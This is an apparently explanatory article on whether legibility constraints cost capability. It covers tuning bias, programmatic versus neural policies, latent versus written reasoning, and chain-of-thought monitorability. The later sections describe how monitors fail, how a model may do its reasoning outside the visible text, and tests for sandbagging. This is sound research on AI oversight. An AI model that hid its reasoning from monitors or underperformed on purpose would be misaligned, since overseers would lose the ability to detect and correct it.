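To reach 74%, the legible system needs half as many examples as the unconstrained one, so the multiplier is 0.5. At 78%, the multiplier is 1. At 79%, it is about 1.7, because the unconstrained system needs about 4,760 examples if its accuracy rises evenly with each doubling. The legible system never reaches 82% in this range, so we can't calculate a multiplier for that target from these data. A study should therefore report the target along with the multiplier. The knee X-ray result corresponds to a multiplier of about 0.25 at the accuracy the ordinary network reached with all the data.

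### Putting a price on annotation

A multiplier that counts only examples gives an X-ray with one label the same weight as one with eleven. Suppose that labelling an X-ray with a diagnosis costs \$2, and labelling it with ten concepts costs another \$6. An unconstrained system needs 10,000 X-rays with diagnoses to reach the target accuracy, and a legible one needs 2,500 with both diagnoses and concepts. Labelling costs \$20,000 for either system (10,000 × \$2 and 2,500 × \$8), even though the legible one needs a quarter as many X-rays.

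If $p_y$ is the price of the main label and $p_c$ the price of all the concept labels for one example, the legible system's labels are cheaper only when

$$M_D\,(p_y+p_c)<p_y.$$

With a multiplier of 0.25, the legible system is cheaper to label only if the concept labels cost less than three times as much as the diagnosis. If each X-ray also costs \$10 to collect, the totals become \$120,000 for the unconstrained system and \$45,000 for the legible one, which needs far fewer images.

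Prices also let us compare annotation with compute. The concept labels in this example cost \$15,000, which would buy 6,000 hours on a chip that rents for \$2.50 an hour. An unconstrained developer might prefer to spend the money on more X-rays, so a fair comparison should give both sides the same total budget and let each spend it however helps most.

Annotation doesn't always have to be complete. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) tested models on a set of bird photographs with labels for only some of the 112 concepts. Accuracy fell only slightly for two flexible designs, but stricter bottlenecks were more sensitive to the missing labels. A stricter constraint can therefore require more annotation as well as reduce accuracy.

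A model can also do the labelling. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a method in which a model labels about 1,000 images per concept, in grids of 25. Ten concepts would take about 400 requests, 40 for each concept. At an assumed 5 cents per request, the labels would cost about \$20 instead of \$15,000. The legible system would then be much cheaper, if the model's labels were as accurate as the doctors' and 1,000 per concept were enough. But it would depend on a stronger and probably illegible model, as a distilled tree depends on its teacher.

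## How much of a gap comes from unequal tuning?

Developers usually train a system several times, changing the learning rate or another hyperparameter each time, and report the best result. A team that tries 39 configurations of an unconstrained system and 3 of a legible one will probably find a gap, even if the two methods are equally good. Testing on new problems would expose a score that was high by luck, but it wouldn't remove this gap, because the best of 39 configurations usually is better than the best of 3.

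### The best of n trials

Suppose each trial uses randomly chosen settings and, for both methods, any score between 60 and 80 is equally likely. The best of $n$ trials is below $v$ only if all $n$ are, which has a probability of $((v-60)/20)^n$. The expected best score is therefore

$$60+20\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The expected best score is 75 after 3 trials and 79.5 after 39, a gap of 4.5 points even though the methods don't really differ. Most of the gap comes from tuning one method too little. Doubling its 3 trials would raise its expected best score by 2.1 points, while doubling the other method's 39 would add only 0.25.

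Real scores don't follow such a neat pattern, but a team can estimate the same curve from trials it has already run. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give the formula

$$\hat{\mathbb E}[V_n^*]=\sum_v v\,\big[\hat P(V\le v)^n-\hat P(V<v)^n\big].$$

Here $V_n^*$ is the best of $n$ scores, and $\hat P(V\le v)$ is the share of the team's trials that scored $v$ or less. The bracketed term is the estimated probability that the best of the $n$ scores is exactly $v$. If four trials scored 60, 70, 74 and 80, then for $n=2$ the bracketed terms are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the expected best score is 75.

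*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that this estimate is biased and finds that it tends to be too low. In the example, the formula allows both draws to pick the same trial. Averaging the higher score over the six pairs of different trials gives 76.3 instead. The difference is small when a team has run many more trials than $n$.

Dodge and colleagues used their curves to compare logistic regression with a neural network at sorting sentences into five grades of sentiment, running 50 random configurations of each. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with a budget of fewer than 10 trials, and the network did with a larger budget. If logistic regression counts as the legible system, a team with 5 trials per method would expect to report a gain from legibility, while a team with 50 would expect to report a loss. Both could be right for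 their own budgets, but readers would need to know those budgets. Dodge and colleagues also checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that none reported everything they recommend reporting.

### Which side gets less tuning?

Unequal tuning can push the measured gap either way, depending on which side falls further short of its best.

People who invent a legible method have more reason to tune it than to tune the baseline, and an under-tuned baseline makes the gap look smaller than it is. This can happen without dishonesty. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) calls extra tuning of a new method "nearly unavoidable", because developing a method means trying it repeatedly.

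The opposite bias comes from settings that other people found years earlier. For example, Kirchner and colleagues took most of their settings from the defaults for ChatGPT's post-training. Suppose earlier work on an unconstrained method has already ruled out bad settings, so that its trials score anywhere between 76 and 80, while trials of a new legible method score anywhere between 60 and 80. After 3 trials each, the expected best scores are 79 and 75. The legible method would need 19 trials to reach an expected best of 79, but a paper could truthfully report that each method got 3 trials.

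### Identical settings

Some researchers try to be fair by training both systems with identical settings, as Oskin did with legible and conventional transformers. This works only if both systems do best with the same settings. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports different best values for weight decay, a setting that shrinks a network's weights a little at each training step. The best value was about 0.1 for AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, and about 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimizer. Using either value for both would handicap one of them. A legibility constraint may change training much more than swapping optimizers does.

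The same architecture can need different settings on different data. Melis and colleagues tuned a small LSTM (an older type of language network) on one collection of text, then trained it on another with the same settings. Its perplexity on the second collection was 83.2, and fell to 69.1 when they tuned it on that collection. A comparison could easily produce a difference of that size if one model was tuned on the data being used and the other kept settings from elsewhere.

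### Rankings that retuning overturned

In their main experiment, Melis and colleagues compared LSTMs with two newer designs that had published better results, using the same automatic tuner for all three. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, the results were:

| Architecture | Published perplexity (size) | Perplexity after retuning (24 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million) | 58.3 |
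| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| NAS, designed by automated search | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last to first. The highway network improved least, which Melis and colleagues think is because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly. They considered a difference of 1.0 reliable, so the highway network's published lead of 3.6 over the LSTM would have looked convincing. The LSTM also came first on a second data set and tied with the highway network on a third.

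Wen and colleagues found the same problem in recent claims that new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Several of those papers used an established AdamW recipe from GPT-3 that wasn't well tuned for a model with only 100 million parameters. Changing just the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast at that size. If a legible model had matched the untuned baseline, its developers would have reported a compute multiplier of 1 when the true figure was about 2.

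The team then tuned AdamW and its rivals separately. They changed one setting at a time, kept a change only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and continued until nothing helped. They calculated each speed-up by estimating how much data AdamW would need to reach the rival's loss and dividing that by the amount the rival had used. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the speed-up was only about 1.1 times. They also found that the ranking could change late in training, so comparing models before training finishes can give the wrong ranking.

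The fall from 1.4 to 1.1 may be partly due to tuning. A full search for every optimizer at the largest size would have taken too much compute, so Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings from smaller models. They checked the prediction for AdamW with a full search, but they don't describe a similar check for its rivals. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) uses different rules to adjust the settings as models grow, and reports that three rivals stay about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The capability cost of legibility could appear to grow with scale for the same reason, if a team tunes the legible method on small models and the settings don't suit large ones.

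### Programs and neural policies

A programmatic policy controls an agent with a short program instead of a neural network. One such program, for a simulated racing car, aims for a slightly higher engine speed when the car is very close to the centre of the track and a slightly lower one otherwise. Researchers have often reported that programs handle situations outside their training better than networks do. For example, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that neural policies crashed significantly more often than programs on unfamiliar tracks. This would be a gain from legibility and, like any negative gap, would mean that the search for an unconstrained system had missed a better one.

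Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, tested whether a better search would remove the gain. They suspected that the programs survived unfamiliar tracks because they drove more slowly. The original networks had learned from the reward

$$\beta V\cos\theta-|V\sin\theta|-V|d|,$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ is its angle to the track and $d$ is its distance from the centre. The first term rewards speed along the track, and the others penalise drifting and straying. The team lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5, which makes speed worth less relative to the penalties.

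| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76% finished) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69% finished) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (all finished) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (all finished) |

The lap times support the explanation, but the percentages overstate how reliable the cautious networks are, because they exclude networks that never learned to complete their training track. Only 13 of 30 learned to complete the first track, and only 4 of 15 the second. A developer could fairly discard the failures, since they are visible during training, but would still have spent compute on those runs. On the first group of tracks, the program was also faster than the cautious network every time.

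In a second set of tasks, a simulated robot called Karel moves around a grid. The original researchers trained policies on grids of up to 12 × 12 squares and tested them on 100 × 100. One of their networks saw the whole grid. Another saw only the robot's immediate surroundings, as the programs did, but used an LSTM to remember earlier steps. Rajabpour and colleagues kept the limited view, replaced the LSTM with a simpler network and told it the robot's last action. These are the average scores on the large grids, where 1 is perfect:

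| Task | Program | Better of the original networks | Simpler network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stair climber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Top off | 0.21 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Four corners | 0.45 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

A network given only the squares around it can learn a rule such as "follow the right-hand wall", which works in a maze of any size. But the limited view can also lower performance. On the small harvester grid, the network with the limited view scored 0.59, while the one given the whole grid scored 0.90.

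The comparison now favours the networks. The team tried 216 combinations of settings for the simpler network, with three training runs each, but copied the programs' scores, including those for the racing programs, from the original paper. The results refute the claim that networks can't generalise on these tasks, but they don't show how well the programs would have done with a similar amount of new tuning.

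On a third task, getting a car out of a parking space, the team retrained both the programs and the networks. The networks succeeded more often than the programs in training (86% of attempts against 26%) but about equally often when the space was tighter (18% against 16%). Two of 30 programs and none of 15 networks solved all 100 of the tighter cases. This is weak evidence that programs are better, because if networks solved them all at the programs' rate of one in 15, a sample of 15 networks would still include no successes about 36% of the time. The team searched 324 combinations of settings for the networks but describes no such search for the programs.

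Rajabpour and colleagues also propose a task on which programs should beat networks, a maze with wide corridors where following a wall doesn't work. A program written by a language model solved every maze, while networks with memory scored about 0.1. The team describes the task as one in which the agent senses only the squares around it, but the program could look up the position of every wall and the goal. It also used breadth-first search, an algorithm that probably appeared many times in the language model's training data. The program's lead may therefore come from extra information rather than from being a program.

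A later version of the study, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, separates two conditions for success. Some policy of the chosen type must be able to solve the new situations, and the training method must be able to find it. More tuning can help only with the second condition. On most of the racing and Karel tasks, the original networks met the first condition but not the second.

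Some handicaps come from the test rather than from a method's settings. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a robot test in which three neural policies score at most 0.01 when the goal of a task changes, while two program-based methods score 0.16 and 0.67. But the test's published code takes each instruction from a file name that doesn't change with the goal, so the neural policies are still given the old task. If the published scores came from that code, tuning could not have raised the neural policies' scores much.

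### The same search for both sides

Cerrato, Vallenas Coronel and colleagues (2022) ran a more even comparison in *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors*. Their networks adjust data about people so that later predictions depend less on a protected attribute such as ethnicity. An ordinary network of this kind turns each person's data into numbers with no obvious meaning. The constrained version must instead output a correction to each original feature. A reader can then see, for example, how far the network raised or lowered a law student's admission-test score, though not how it calculated the change.

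The team made legible versions of four existing networks and trained each pair of legible and unconstrained networks 100 times while searching for the best settings. They chose the settings on one part of the data and tested on 15 held-out parts. In nearly every case they found no statistically significant difference between the two versions.

The exception was a network that ranks law students. The legible version was significantly better on one measure, which compares how accurately the network ranks pairs of students from different groups. It was significantly worse on another, which compares a group's share of the top places with its share of all the students. The search had maximised the sum of the two scores, so a loss on one could be outweighed by a larger gain on the other.

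Both of these measure fairness, as did all the others in the matched comparison. The paper's abstract also reports no loss in ranking or classification performance, but that evidence comes from a separate experiment with only three held-out parts, in which the search again maximised fairness. A search that maximised accuracy might have found a gap. Even for fairness, the team tested only for a difference, not for equivalence.

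### Ways to equalise tuning

The simplest remedy is to give each side the same number of trials, but this tends to favour the method with fewer settings to tune. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) gives every model 30 random trials, but tunes five settings for XGBoost and only two for EBM, a legible additive model. Suppose a good result requires every setting to be in the best fifth of its range. Thirty trials would then find a good combination about 71% of the time with two settings and 1% of the time with five. XGBoost's real disadvantage is probably much smaller, because some settings matter very little in practice.

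The value of a trial also depends on the search method. Melis and colleagues' tuner learned from earlier trials and needed about 1,500 to find its best result. A grid with five values for each of six settings would have taken 15,625 trials. (The paper says nearly 8,000, because it calculates $6^5$ instead of $5^6$.)

Researchers can instead equalise the compute that each side spends on the search. This suits a developer with a fixed compute budget, but it penalises methods that are slow to train. If each trial of the legible method takes ten times as much compute, the legible method gets 4 trials while the baseline gets 40. With scores between 60 and 80, the expected best score is 76 for the legible method and 79.5 for the baseline. The gap of 3.5 points is a real loss for this developer, but it would almost disappear for one who had enough compute for 40 trials of each.

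The search budget also has to include everything a method uses. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) gives programs and networks the same number of environment resets, or fresh starts at the task. That count leaves out the compute used by the language model that writes the programs.

An independent team has no reason to favour either side, which is a strength of Melis and colleagues' study. But independent teams can disagree. Wen and colleagues ranked Muon above Mars, while another group that tested many of the same optimizers ranked Mars above Muon. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is that the other group mostly processed much less text per training step, which suits Mars. A team new to a legible method may also miss settings its inventors would have known to try, so the inventors should at least be able to suggest a search range.

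Curves like those of Dodge and colleagues give readers the most information, because they show which method is ahead at each budget and whether the lead changes. They need no extra training runs if the team has already searched at random. But they don't cover budgets larger than the team's own, and they don't apply to searches in which each trial depends on the last, including tuning by hand. They also don't count earlier work spent choosing the range of settings.

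None of these remedies makes up for one method having decades more research behind it. A team could give a weight-sparse transformer and an ordinary one 100 trials each, but the architecture, optimizer and chips would still have been developed over years for ordinary networks. The legible method can also have the head start, since statisticians were using logistic regression long before anyone trained a transformer. Either way, the measured gap applies to what developers can build today, and more research on the neglected method could change it. A longer automated search cannot replace that research because it varies only the settings someone thought to include. Rajabpour and colleagues' networks needed a different reward and a different view of the grid, which no search over learning rates would have found.

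## Does reasoning in readable language cost capability?

Most reasoning models already write out their steps in ordinary words. Developers adopted written reasoning because it makes models more accurate, so it becomes a legibility constraint only when a less readable form would work better or more efficiently. People use the phrase "readable reasoning" for three different requirements, and a system can meet one and fail the others.

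| Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | Intermediate steps that the model carries forward as lists of numbers |
| Reasoning in one human language | Text that switches between, say, Chinese and English |
| Reasoning that a monitor can use | Text that omits or obscures something the monitor has to detect |

A chain of thought written in perfect English can still omit a hint that determined the answer, and one that mixes English and Chinese can reveal that hint to any monitor that reads both languages.

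### Words and vectors

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps of calculation it can do before it produces the next token. When it writes an intermediate result, that text goes back in at the first layer and the calculation can continue. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that writing out intermediate results improves accuracy, but the text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model.

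Latent reasoning keeps the repeated calculation but leaves out the words. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives a general form that covers Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, and a related method called CODI:

$$h_t=F(x,e_1,\dots,e_t),\qquad e_{t+1}=g(h_t).$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $F$ is the transformer and $h_t$ is the vector, or list of numbers, it produces at step $t$. An ordinary model would turn $h_t$ into a token. In latent reasoning, the function $g$ passes $h_t$ on as the next input, either unchanged or after a learned adjustment. After a set number of these steps, the model switches back to words to write its answer.

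The main reason to expect an advantage from reasoning in vectors is that a vector can carry far more information than a word. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, whereas a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because later tokens can also use the activations stored in each layer from earlier tokens. In a model that reasons in words, only information going from the last layer back to the first has to pass through the token.

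A developer who can use vectors can also use words, so requiring words cannot raise the best achievable capability. But a model starts out trained on a huge amount of text and with no training in reasoning in vectors, so the usual methods use written reasoning to teach it. Coconut gradually replaces written steps with vectors, and CODI trains the model to compress written solutions into vectors.

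### Latent and written reasoning compared

Early results were mixed. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that written reasoning scores 42.9% on grade-school maths, higher than Coconut, which reasons in vectors. Coconut does better on ProsQA, scoring 97.0% on logic puzzles that require searching through many possible deductions. According to the paper, a vector can keep several lines of reasoning open at once, while a written step commits the model to one, which helps with exact arithmetic.

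It is less clear how much of Coconut's success comes from reasoning in vectors. The same paper finds that Coconut is highly sensitive to its training curriculum, the schedule on which vectors replace written steps, so some of that success may come from the training instead.

Comparisons like these also need to match compute. A vector step and a written token each take one pass through the network, so they use about the same compute, but the number of steps can differ greatly. According to *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026), earlier latent methods fix the amount of reasoning during training, whereas a model that reasons in words chooses how much to write. If a written solution takes 60 tokens and a latent one takes 6 vectors, the latent model uses about a tenth of the compute for its reasoning, so a lower score doesn't show that it would do worse with equal compute.

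Much of the work from 2026 concerns looped models, which run the same layers several times before producing each token. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) compares a looped model with an ordinary 48-layer model that uses the same inference compute. The researchers chose a learning rate separately for each depth and trained each model three times. On a test of English grammar, the looped model scored 76.2% and the ordinary one 70.8%. Neither model writes out any reasoning, so the result compares two kinds of unreadable calculation.

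*There Is No Free Loop* (2026) reviews other compute-matched results. Looped models trained from scratch reason well but predict text less accurately than ordinary models trained with the same compute. When developers add a fixed number of loops to a pretrained model, the model does worse than its baseline at equal inference compute, though letting the number of loops vary helps. The paper criticises earlier work for not comparing looped models with the same model given the same extra training but no loop, or with other uses of the loop's inference compute, such as writing a longer chain of thought.

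Written and latent reasoning can also work together. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) compares a looped model with a version further trained to write its reasoning as well. On reasoning-heavy tests, the paper reports a combined gain larger than the sum of the separate gains. But the second version had extra training and wrote more text, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the words themselves.

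*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) compares three explanations for why written reasoning helps: the content of the text, the hidden activity behind it, and the extra computation that comes with producing more tokens. It favours hidden activity as a working hypothesis but accepts that extra computation improves performance. If extra computation were the whole explanation, reasoning in vectors and reasoning in words would work equally well with the same compute, and requiring words would not reduce capability.

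None of these results shows that reasoning in words lowers capability in general. But latent methods are new, so the earlier problem of unequal development applies here too. A method that trained reasoning in vectors as effectively as current methods train written reasoning might do better than both written reasoning and current latent methods.

### Keeping to one language

DeepSeek's language-consistency reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. The company adds this share directly to the reward for a correct answer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the change slightly lowers performance, which DeepSeek accepted because people find the text more readable. Researchers tested this effect by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the reward. Maths scores were about the same, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

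The form of the reward helps to explain why the loss was small. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and training maximises the expected total reward. Let $p_0$ be the accuracy of the most accurate model that training could produce, and $s_0$ the share of its words in the target language. Let $p_1$ and $s_1$ be the same quantities for the model with the highest total reward. Then $p_1+s_1\ge p_0+s_0$, so

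$$p_0-p_1\;\le\;s_1-s_0\;\le\;1-s_0.$$

With ideal training, the language reward can't lower accuracy by more than the share of words that were originally in the wrong language. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) measured this share for R1-Zero, a DeepSeek model trained without the reward. When R1-Zero solved maths problems in Chinese, only 0.82% of its tokens were in another language, so the loss would be less than 1 percentage point. Real training can fall short of the ideal. R1-Zero may also mix languages more in normal use, because Li and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token instead of sampling.

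Li and colleagues found a much larger loss when they imposed one language after training. They gave QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, 500 maths problems in Chinese and blocked it from using English words. Its accuracy was 5.6 percentage points lower than when it could choose its language freely. Their significance test implies a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 9 points.

Blocking words in a finished model is a harsh way to impose the constraint. Without blocking, QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese problems, often to use an English technical term. "Undefined", for example, is one token in English, while the Chinese alternatives take two and are more ambiguous. Training under the constraint would have let the model learn to work without such terms, as the 7-billion-parameter model in DeepSeek's experiment could. Li and colleagues acknowledge that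 the blocking itself may lower performance.

The loss also depends on which language the developer requires. When the same problems were in English, the model used Chinese in only three of its 500 answers (0.6%). Because it always chose the most likely token, blocking Chinese could not have changed the other answers. Requiring English for English problems therefore lowers accuracy by at most 0.6 points. With a free choice of language, the model did about equally well on the Chinese and English versions. A developer who needs the reasoning in one language, but doesn't mind which, could use English at almost no loss and have the reasoning translated into Chinese afterwards.

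On fill-in-the-blank questions from China's college entrance exam, the Chinese-only version scored higher than the unconstrained one. The unconstrained model could have stayed in Chinese too, so it must have switched languages at the wrong times. Li and colleagues tried to improve its choices with a small network that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a switch will help. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the maths problems and 2.9 on the exam questions, though these gains varied considerably between test splits. Compared with this improved model, requiring Chinese would lower accuracy on the maths problems by about 7 points instead of 5.6.

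The tradeoff between readability and capability may differ for people who write in languages other than English or Chinese. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that models are most likely to mix languages when the prompt is in another language. Models also mix languages more on harder tasks, so a test on easy problems could miss a loss of capability on hard ones.

### Text that nobody can follow

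In 2025, Jose reported that reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, sometimes write long stretches of nonsensical words in their chains of thought before giving a readable answer. In one experiment, R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, and GPT-4o graded the legibility of the reasoning. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeats the experiment with a different company running R1.

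| Measure | Jose's run | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility (higher is worse) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning with an illegibility of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The two providers were supposed to be running the same model, so the first had probably set it up badly. Jose found this convincing and wrote that he should have tested the providers' capability before relying on them. A faulty setup can garble the reasoning and also make the answers worse, which makes legible reasoning look more accurate even if legibility itself has no effect.

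Jose still thinks that models get some benefit from illegible text. Researchers can test this by deleting the illegible parts and having the model answer from the rest. If accuracy falls, the deleted text was useful. But the fall can overstate the capability cost of requiring legibility, because a model that had to be legible could write something readable instead. Suppose a model scores 70% with its full reasoning, 50% with only the legible parts, and 69% after learning to reason legibly throughout. The capability cost is then 1 point, even though deleting the illegible parts lowers accuracy by 20 points.

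A closer approximation is to sample many answers to the same question and compare the more and less legible ones. Jose did this with 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness, though legible reasoning did better on some questions and worse on others. If this holds for properly configured models, a developer could discard illegible reasoning and try again with little effect on average accuracy, but this would take extra compute. If a share $q$ of attempts is illegible, getting a legible one takes $1/(1-q)$ attempts on average, or 1.25 when $q$ is 20%.

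It is also hard to measure how common the problem is. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes trouble reproducing the illegible reasoning researchers have seen in OpenAI's models when using open models. It also describes limitations of using a language model as the judge. Jose had heard a similar criticism of his own grader, which scored some reasoning poorly when it was hard to follow but still legible.

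### Scoring a monitor

Readable reasoning can still be useless for oversight. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) describes two ways a monitor can fail. The text may lack the relevant information, or it may contain the information in a form the monitor can't understand. But the text doesn't have to record everything. If a model multiplies two long numbers without writing that 2 × 2 = 4, a monitor that already knows this can still follow the calculation.

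OpenAI's score for monitorability, called g-mean², is

$$\text{true positive rate}\times\text{true negative rate}.$$

The true positive rate is the share of cases with a property, such as cheating, that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest answers scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it never clears an honest answer. One that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25, so a low score above 0 may be no better than chance.

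Many of the tests add a misleading hint to a question and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint influenced the answer. The monitor's score needs adjusting because the model might have given the hinted answer anyway. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) describes the calculation. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 50% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for 30 of the 50 points, or 60% of the hinted answers. If the monitor flags 45% of the hinted answers, its adjusted true positive rate is 45/60, or 75%.

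### The monitorability tax

OpenAI's "monitorability tax" is the cost of replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model is easier to monitor, probably in part because a larger network does more calculation per token and so can do more of its reasoning outside the text.

OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then gave each the same reinforcement-learning problems in maths, science and coding. It measured capability as the average score on three standard tests in those subjects. It ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort to compare monitorability at equal capability and capability at equal inference compute. According to OpenAI, a smaller model using the same inference compute as a larger one is slightly less capable but much more monitorable.

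The comparison has several limits. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was a noticeable outlier. The capability tests covered the same subjects as the training, so the tradeoff may differ in other subjects. The researchers also estimated results between the effort levels they measured, and they did not count the time users wait for an answer.

The budget should also include the monitor's compute. In this invented example, inference takes two operations per parameter for each token, and a monitor with 10 billion parameters reads the whole chain of thought.

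| Quantity | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 80 billion | 10 billion |
| Tokens of reasoning | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| Operations to write the reasoning | 160 trillion | 240 trillion |
| Operations for the monitor to read it | 20 trillion | 240 trillion |
| Total | 180 trillion | 480 trillion |

The small model uses 1.5 times as much compute for the reasoning alone, and about 2.7 times as much with the monitor included. But it takes less compute to pretrain, which could outweigh the difference if the developer doesn't use the model much. A company with hundreds of millions of users would care far more about the compute needed for each answer.

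OpenAI also tried a method that uses less compute, in which the model is asked a follow-up question, such as whether it used the hint. Monitoring the reasoning the model wrote in response improved monitorability, particularly when the original reasoning was short. Reading only its answer to the follow-up helped less. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary. Developers can limit the added compute by asking follow-ups selectively. If they ask one in 5% of cases, and each uses as much compute as the original answer, average inference compute rises by 5%.

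### Monitorability as a "free gift"

Earlier work found that reinforcement learning for correct answers can make reasoning easier to monitor, even though monitorability isn't part of the reward. Xiong and colleagues tested how widely this holds by training two models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, on maths, code, science, instruction-following or mixtures of these. Monitorability usually rose quickly and then levelled off. Averaged over the two models, the peak gain in the first 300 steps ranged from 0.06 for science to 0.17 for instruction-following. Over the next 500 steps, the change ranged from a fall of 0.04 to a gain of 0.09.

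Adding instruction-following exercises to the other subjects raised the peak score from 0.54 to 0.63 for the larger model and from 0.42 to 0.50 for the smaller one. But the exercises may also have reduced capability, since training on instruction-following alone made the smaller model easier to monitor but substantially worse at other tasks. To find out, we would have to compare the capability of models given the same amount of training on each mixture, not just check that both improved.

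Xiong and colleagues' finding about length appears to contradict OpenAI's. They trained the smaller model on the same maths problems with different limits on how much it could write. Raising the limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered its average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29, while its performance improved slightly. They suggest that a generous limit encourages rambling, repetitive reasoning that is harder to monitor.

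OpenAI varied how long a finished model reasoned, whereas Xiong and colleagues varied how much a model could write during training and then tested every version with the same limit. The results can both be true, because a model trained with a higher limit may learn to write less informatively, while any given model may still reveal more when it writes more.

The "gift" and the "tax" also use different baselines. Suppose that reinforcement learning raises a large model's accuracy from 40% to 60% and its monitorability from 0.30 to 0.45, while a smaller model using the same inference compute reaches 58% accuracy and 0.65 monitorability. The large model gained 0.15 in monitorability without being rewarded for it, but a developer who needs a score of 0.65 has to use the smaller model and lose 2 points of accuracy. The two studies agree about the course of training, since OpenAI also found that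 monitorability rose early in reinforcement learning and then changed little.

OpenAI's researchers warn that limiting the length of reasoning during training could reduce monitorability, because it encourages models to reason less. Xiong and colleagues found the opposite, though only for one small model trained on maths.

Part of that result may be noise. Xiong and colleagues keep only problems where the hinted answer was more common with the hint in their samples, but this can happen by chance even when the hint had no effect. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time with or without the hint, and researchers collect four answers each way. The hinted answer will be more common with the hint about 32% of the time. These problems then count as cases of influence, so a monitor that correctly finds no influence scores 0 on them.

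Guan and colleagues found that this had misled OpenAI. During one large training run, monitorability appeared to fall on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, because the model had mostly stopped sandbagging and there was little for the monitor to detect. They solve this by using 60% of the samples to decide whether a hint had a real effect and the rest to calculate the score. Under the new rule, too few problems qualified after about 600 training steps to report a score. If Xiong and colleagues' models followed hints less often when trained with a higher limit, the same kind of error could explain some of the fall from 0.36 to 0.29.

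### The newest models

OpenAI has published results from its full set of monitorability tests for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and has promised to do the same for future frontier reasoning models. Guan and colleagues say the company tries to avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought itself so that it stays informative. In September 2026, OpenAI said monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra.

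Several of the effects described above could produce such a decrease. A larger network can do more of its reasoning between tokens, and a more efficient one may write less. Harder tasks may also contribute, since Xiong and colleagues found lower monitorability on harder test problems. A fall in the score doesn't show which of these is responsible. It also doesn't measure a capability cost, which would be the performance OpenAI had to give up to restore monitorability to its earlier level on the same budget.
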